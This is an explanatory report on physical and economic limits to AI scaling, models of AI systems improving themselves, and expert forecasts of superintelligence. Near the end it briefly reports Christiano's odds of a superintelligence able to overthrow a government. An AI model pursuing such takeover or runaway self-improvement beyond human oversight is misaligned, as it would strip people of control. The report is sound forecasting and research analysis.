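Running a million AI systems at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or about one brain's worth of computing by Carlsmith's estimate, would take 10^21 FLOP/s. A B200 chip provides 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts, so the systems would need 500,000 chips and 500 megawatts. Cooling, networking and other equipment might add another 250 megawatts.

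| Share of chip capacity in use | B200 chips | Power for the chips | Power including other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 million | 0.5 GW | 0.75 GW |
| 20% | 2.5 million | 2.5 GW | 3.75 GW |
| 5% | 10 million | 10 GW | 15 GW |

The figures in the lower rows are somewhat too high, because an underused chip draws less than its full power. The largest AI campuses due for completion in 2026 need about one gigawatt each. One campus could run the million systems if its software were nearly perfect, and a handful could run them at the efficiency of a typical training run. By comparison, a million human brains need 20 megawatts.

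In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one campus could obtain 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a training run spread over several sites could use 2 to 45 gigawatts. Waiting for turbines, transformers and grid connections can delay a data centre by years. But *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (Ho et al., 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Electricity is cheap compared with chips. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt for five years costs about $3,500, while a B200 chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a developer can afford to pay well above the normal price to get power sooner. Electricity shortages would therefore slow progress but are unlikely to stop it.

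Waste heat could stop growth on Earth in the very long run, though Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect it to become the main bottleneck in the coming decades. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Adding 1% to that as waste heat would take about 60 times humanity's current power use, enough to run B200 chips with the computing power of more than two trillion human brains. Solar power would raise the limit further, because most of the heat it releases comes from sunlight the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

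### Chip supply

The H100, an earlier Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The million systems would need about a fifteenth of that supply if the chips ran at full efficiency, or about a third at 20% efficiency.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that a single training run could use the equivalent of about 100 million H100 chips by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The main constraints were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Manufacturers can expand both, but new factories take years to build.

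A sudden disruption to the chip supply would be more serious. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and a war there could cut off most new supply for years. Developers could still use their existing chips and improve their algorithms, so the disruption would probably cause a long delay rather than a permanent halt.

### The limits of present transistors

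Conventional chips lose energy when transistors switch, when current meets resistance in the wires and when charge leaks through transistors that are off. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) adds up the minimum losses and estimates that CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips, could become about 200 times as efficient as it was then. At the 27% annual improvement seen between Nvidia's V100 and B200, manufacturers would reach that limit in about 22 years.

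This floor is far above the Landauer limit. Once chips reached it, more computing would require more power or a different technology, such as reversible computing. But the floor is too far off to support Dettmers's deadline of 2027.

### Training data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text that is good enough for training, and that developers would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation shows how much computing that text could support. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, and DeepMind's work on Chinchilla suggests about 20 tokens per parameter. With 3 × 10^14 tokens, the best model would have 1.5 × 10^13 parameters, and training it would take

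6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 2.7 × 10^28 FLOPs

A training run that used all the available text would take over a thousand times as much computing as GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold per year, and at that rate a run would need all the text by about 2028. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text a few times or using images and video.

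They can also have models generate data. Dettmers himself helped develop one way to do this, which he describes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026). His team gave a model working code, told it that there was a bug near a randomly chosen function and recorded what it did. There was usually no bug, but the model made sensible improvements anyway. The team can ask about 51 types of bug, so a codebase with 1,000 functions can yield 51,000 records. A smaller model trained on these records matched the larger model that produced them, and with enough data surpassed it on that codebase.

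Generated data works best where a computer can check the results, so a shortage of text would slow some kinds of progress much more than others. Genewein and colleagues think data from simulations and from agents' own experience could make the transition relatively smooth.

### Research gets harder

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend called Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each of the roughly 21 doublings they studied needed about 14% more researchers than the one before.

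This supports Dettmers's third step if progress is measured in doublings, since keeping the doubling rate steady required an exponentially growing workforce. The evidence looks much less discouraging if progress is measured by the number of transistors on a chip, which grew about two-million-fold while the workforce grew 18-fold.

If the number of researchers stopped growing and the pattern held, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the one before. After ten more doublings, the next would take over seven years instead of two. Progress would slow greatly, but never stop, unless something other than people, such as AI systems, could do more of the research.

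## Could AI systems rapidly improve themselves past human level?

AI systems could rapidly improve themselves past human level if each improvement sped up AI research enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements. Nobody knows whether that will happen. Economists who tried to measure the effect in September 2026 estimated that it was a little over half as strong as it would need to be, and rising.

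### Good and Chalmers

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Good introduced the term in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument then goes:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
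2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Each new machine could do the same in turn. (Good leaves this step implicit.)
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Runaway improvement is not certain even if every machine designs a better one, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first.

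Good's definition also compares the machine with individual people, who don't design computers on their own. A machine cleverer than any one engineer might still design worse chips than a company with thousands of engineers.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He used "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

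1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers defended the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can extend. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it to produce greater intelligence, whereas programmers can keep working on a program. For the third premise, he assumed that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems.

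Chalmers used "soon" loosely. He allowed decades for the second and third steps and centuries for the first, so someone could accept his whole argument without expecting rapid progress.

### A simple model

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and let "capability" mean the amount of research they can do per month. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

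To double capability once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But the systems now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
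|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, the time between doublings shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. With r = 1, capability grows exponentially at a constant rate. With r = 0.5, capability keeps growing, but after a few doublings the growth would be too slow for most people to notice.

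The table shows that the size of r matters even when it is above 1, though people often consider only whether it exceeds 1. At r = 1.2, improvement accelerates, but ten doublings still take more than six years.

Ten doublings would mean about a thousand times as much research per month, which isn't the same as a system a thousand times as intelligent. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion", since the same process could produce a huge number of ordinary researchers. Such a group might or might not amount to a superintelligence, because it would face the same limits as many copies of one mind.

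### Why growth would level off

No real quantity of this kind reaches infinity after 41 months. The model fails before then because r doesn't stay constant. As algorithms approach the best possible on the available chips, r falls below 1. Genewein and colleagues write that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end.

Ord adds a limit that economists' models tend to omit, which he calls the generation time. This is how long an AI system takes to design and train its successor. The successor can't help until it is finished, a delay that smooth equations leave out. Ord proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite at any finite date, however large the gain from each generation.

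For example, suppose that r = 2, each generation doubles capability, and training a new generation takes at least a week. From the thirteenth doubling onwards, the model's doubling times would be shorter than this minimum, so growth would instead stop accelerating and settle at one doubling per week until it neared some ceiling. Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth would accelerate as machines take over the work, then become a fast but steady exponential, and then plateau.

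Capability would still be about 4,000 times its starting level after twelve doublings, so the absence of a true infinity is not much comfort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, which does not require infinite growth.

The ceiling on self-improvement could also be low. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) works out how limits on a facility's power, cooling, memory and data transfer can rule out runaway growth. Ord lists other possible ceilings, including a lack of training data and flaws in the AI system that starts the process. He adds that even unlimited computing might not help much with tasks whose answers can't be checked.

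Cunningham and colleagues describe a related outcome, in which AI becomes superhuman at making algorithms more efficient but improves much less at other valuable work. Such an AI could drive the feedback loop of self-improvement without being superintelligent, because superintelligence requires superhuman ability at nearly all valuable work.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in the effort put into improving it. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, started from image recognition, where Epoch AI's data implied an r of about 1.4. They concluded that r could well exceed 1 for AI research as a whole. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

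That range runs from a rapid intelligence explosion to self-improvement that soon slows down. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find that earlier estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial chance that r is above 1, but they think those estimates come from weak data and badly specified models.

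Cunningham and colleagues make a simpler calculation for today's leading developers. Both staff and AI chips have grown roughly threefold per year, so they assume total research effort has too. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, then r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the borderline. But they also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, each of which gives a different r.

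| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds gains of several times per year in pretraining, but its author doesn't trust the specific numbers. The figure for research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than threefold, the true r is lower than the table shows.

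A more basic problem is that the number of researchers and the number of chips grew together, so the data don't show how much of the progress each caused. In an explosion driven by software alone, only the researchers would grow in number. If chips caused half of past progress, an r of 1.4 for both together might be only 0.7 for researchers alone, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating.

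Feedback through the wider economy could make up for this. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. Better software speeds up research elsewhere, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. However, the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI can do that.

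### Could a lack of experiments stop the loop?

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing power. If a million AI systems doing this research had to share the chips that a thousand people use now, most might spend their time waiting. But better researchers might design smaller experiments and choose them more carefully.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for the shortage, and an explosion needs only r above 1. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually limits useful research effort. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve,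 by enough that human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour of 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion.

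But models also grew, and results from a small model might not apply to a large one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the latest models, the cost of each experiment had risen faster than pay, yet the companies had not shifted their spending towards people. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

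The answer depends almost entirely on how one counts experiments. Whitfill and Wu's study clarifies the dispute but does little to settle it, because they had only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, and had to guess some of the inputs. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs.

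*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only when AI can replace human thinking in research and leaves out experiments. Such a model can identify one requirement for an intelligence explosion, but it can't show that an explosion would happen.

### Chollet's objection

A main argument of the AI researcher François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* is that intelligence doesn't reside in a brain alone. People solve problems with bodies, tools, books and institutions, he argued, and most very clever people accomplish nothing extraordinary. He concluded that improving an AI system's "brain" would achieve little by itself.

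This objection is stronger against a lone program rewriting itself in isolation than against a company running millions of AI researchers, since those researchers would have the same libraries, tools and colleagues that human researchers do. Their effect would be more like a sudden increase in the number of scientists than the arrival of one genius.

Chollet's second argument is that self-improving systems already exist and their progress isn't explosive. Science, for example, produces tools that help scientists, yet he thinks it progresses roughly linearly even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially.

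Whether progress is linear can depend on the units. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is obviously more natural.

Civilisation also fits Chollet's argument poorly. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size. A larger population had more ideas, which helped to feed more people. This faster-than-exponential growth lasted until people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI developers can copy an AI researcher as soon as they have the chips, so falling birth rates wouldn't slow them down.

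### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that expecting this requires strong evidence. His reasons for doubt are that good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and large gains in computing have often produced modest gains in performance.

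The first reason, that ideas get harder to find, is weaker than it sounds because r already accounts for it. In Bloom and his co-authors' study of Moore's law, they did get harder to find, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, each doubling would have taken less than 60% as long as the one before.

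Engineers needed new factories and machines as well as chips, and those take years to build no matter how many researchers there are. Thorstad's point about slow steps is therefore much harder to answer, and it is essentially the same as the dispute about experiments.

He is also right that anyone who predicts an explosion has to supply the evidence. The prediction requires r to stay above 1 through many doublings, and all the data come from the first few.

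### Newport's objection

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, wrote in September 2026 that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence and that many key innovations are still missing (Newport, 2026, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). He thinks AI companies avoid admitting this by claiming that their models will work it out for themselves. He calls self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without dealing with technical details.

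This point has some merit. Most of the models above treat capability as a single number, and their equations don't describe what the AI systems would invent. Ord admits that the field has models of efficiency but lacks the model of intelligence it needs. Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers poorly understand how humans and AI systems differ, and how much extra intelligence helps research. If today's methods can't produce some necessary ability, and the systems built with them can't discover a method that can, then a high r for the efficiency of existing software wouldn't help.

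But people can sometimes forecast progress without knowing the inventions behind it. In 1975 nobody could have described the chips of 2005, yet Moore's law predicted them fairly well. Some of the details Newport asks for also exist. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that searches for better algorithms, reduced the time needed to train a language model by 1%. That is far from an explosion, but it is a measured example of the first step. Newport doesn't name the missing innovations in the essay, so it is hard to tell whether AI systems are getting closer to them.

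### Writing code is only part of research

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated roughly 4 times for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. These productivity figures are workers' own estimates, and even the highest is about half the increase in code.

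A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research project, and that AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the time goes on choosing what to try, waiting for experiments, interpreting the results and checking the AI's work, which may take longer when there is more of it. Extra code may also be less valuable, since people write the most important parts first.

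The improvements themselves are also limited. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development it is good at, and progress then slows until it can help with the others.

### The evidence of late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to raise the productivity of AI research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability by Epoch AI's combined score, and past trends suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises this score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when a 4.5-point gain also doubles the productivity of AI research, an increase of about 15% per point.

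Based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, researchers estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the loop dies out without more chips or people. The researchers stress that this calculation is rough, and they see plenty of evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A higher r would also lower the threshold for such an acceleration. At r = 2, the threshold would be under 8%, and AI would already have passed it.

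METR's time horizons show the clearest acceleration. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, growing just over threefold per year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

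The cause of this fast progress is unclear, because companies were also spending more on chips and training. A longer time horizon is also a narrower achievement than it may seem. Ord points out that it works much like an engineer's "mean time between failures". If a model has a constant chance h of making a fatal error in each hour of work, its time horizon is (ln 2)/h. A horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an error rate of about 2.6% per hour, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that never failed would have an infinite time horizon on such tasks, but it might still learn more slowly than a person or have fewer original ideas.

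Google DeepMind has given two seemingly conflicting accounts of its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

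Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more help every year to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying it. Self-improvement would then be a major cause of progress without accelerating it, which is what the simple model predicts when r is close to 1. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind than the October report covered. The company's index is better evidence than an interview remark of whether progress had sped up by October, though a steady rise on one scale can be an accelerating rise on another.

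## When do experts expect superintelligence, and how good have such forecasts been?

Some experts expect superintelligence in 2027, others expect it decades from now, and some have said it will never arrive. Most large surveys have asked about human-level AI instead, and their respondents have usually given it a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and about 2060. Past forecasts about AI have been both too early and too late, so no single year deserves much weight.

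### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the survey used in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take part and received 170 answers (31%). They asked when a machine would exist that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average.

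Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon such a machine would lead to one that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30.

Critics objected to the choice of respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a specialised field that aims to build it. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni therefore asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose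 never.

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts see superintelligent AI as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked about threats. Russell, one of the four scientists behind the 2014 article, had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Dafoe and Russell added that a headline saying 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable would have fitted the data just as well.

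The two surveys are largely compatible. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's sample gave 2050 as their median date for human-level AI, so most of them would presumably have put superintelligence more than 25 years away too. Etzioni's survey also didn't record how uncertain respondents were. A Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked the same box as one who saw a 1% chance.

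*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023. It drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The survey asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

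Another 774 respondents answered a question about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. They put the chance of this at 50% by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering the occupations question, people had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have imagined employers replacing everyone, although they were told in both questions to consider only what would be feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

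A second difference in the same survey is harder to dismiss, because it came from two ways of asking about the same probability curve. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the tasks question, the first group's curve reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues averaged the two curves, so the 2047 date depends partly on their decision to weight them equally.

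### Forecasts in 2026

According to the same review, nobody had run a newer survey of AI researchers on that scale as of early 2026. Other forecasts had changed a lot by then. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters". Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament on geopolitical questions, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. In April and May 2026 the institute asked both groups about AI that would

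- outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

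It is easy to lose the condition when quoting these dates. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, all on the assumption that the milestone comes this century. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. The date with even odds overall is therefore somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is only approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

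People who work at AI companies tend to expect faster progress. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now. Neither milestone amounts to superintelligence. A system could make one great discovery and still be poor at most other things.

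That autumn, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel greatly shortened his timeline for superintelligence. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Patel concedes that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and hasn't created new theories. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that make models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work.

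One weakness of the analogy is that testing an idea about training may take a large experiment. One reader also objected that he used AI all day at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had long argued that models are less productive because they are weak at learning.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two researchers with different views. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the same chance above 50%, and expects superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that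 the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

### Forecasts that were too early, and too late

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Machines still can't do this. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI being able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

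Simon was more optimistic than many of his colleagues. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, in which 17% expected computers with adult human intelligence in 20 years and 44% said 50 years or more. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of voters thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

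Pessimists have made equally bad forecasts. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This shows that eminent experts can be wrong about their own field, but it is a hand-picked case, and nobody keeps a list of the times experts correctly called something impossible.

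Recent forecasts about AI are better evidence because forecasters recorded them in advance, with dates. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, show how abrupt the change was. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Any plan that assumed such problems would stay out of reach for decades would have been wrong within 14 months.

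AI also nearly reached the level predicted in one short-range forecast months early. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the start of the survey managed tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

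None of this proves that today's forecasts place superintelligence too late. Simon predicted that machines would do everything, including physical work, while the recent surprises were in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer. AI might keep beating forecasts on such tasks for years while some other ability needed for superintelligence lags behind. So far, only the superintelligence forecasts whose dates have passed can be scored.

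### Why informed people disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecast | Year asked | Milestone | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 24 |
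| Grace and colleagues, occupations | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 | 93 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, above a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |

Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, no matter when experts are asked. Three rows of the table fit this pattern, but the 2016 and 2022 versions of Grace and colleagues' survey gave dates 45 and 38 years ahead, so experts may not simply be saying "25 years" when they have no idea. The milestones have also become more demanding. An AI that matched a typical worker in most professions would have met the 2012 standard but would fall well short of the 2026 standard.

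All of these milestones fall far short of Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years. So even if a survey correctly predicts when human-level AI will arrive, superintelligence could still be decades further off.

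Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the AGI conference participants replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors. The conference group's median date for human-level AI was ten years earlier. They also gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest.

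Erdil and Kokotajlo know the same evidence and disagree mainly about bottlenecks. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research completely within a few years and thinks progress would then probably accelerate greatly. Erdil doubts that better software could sustain that acceleration for long with a fixed stock of chips and data. This is the unsettled dispute over whether r stays above 1 and whether a lack of experiments holds research back.

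Financial interests may also influence forecasts. Anthropic can raise more money if investors believe powerful AI is close, and people who believe this are more likely to apply for a job there. Its staff also see unreleased models and use AI more intensively than most people, so their optimism could come from better information. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a task suited to it to a quarter or less, against 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The survey can't separate these explanations. But a person's employer doesn't determine their forecast, since Erdil works for a leading AI company and gives later dates than Patel, who doesn't work for one.

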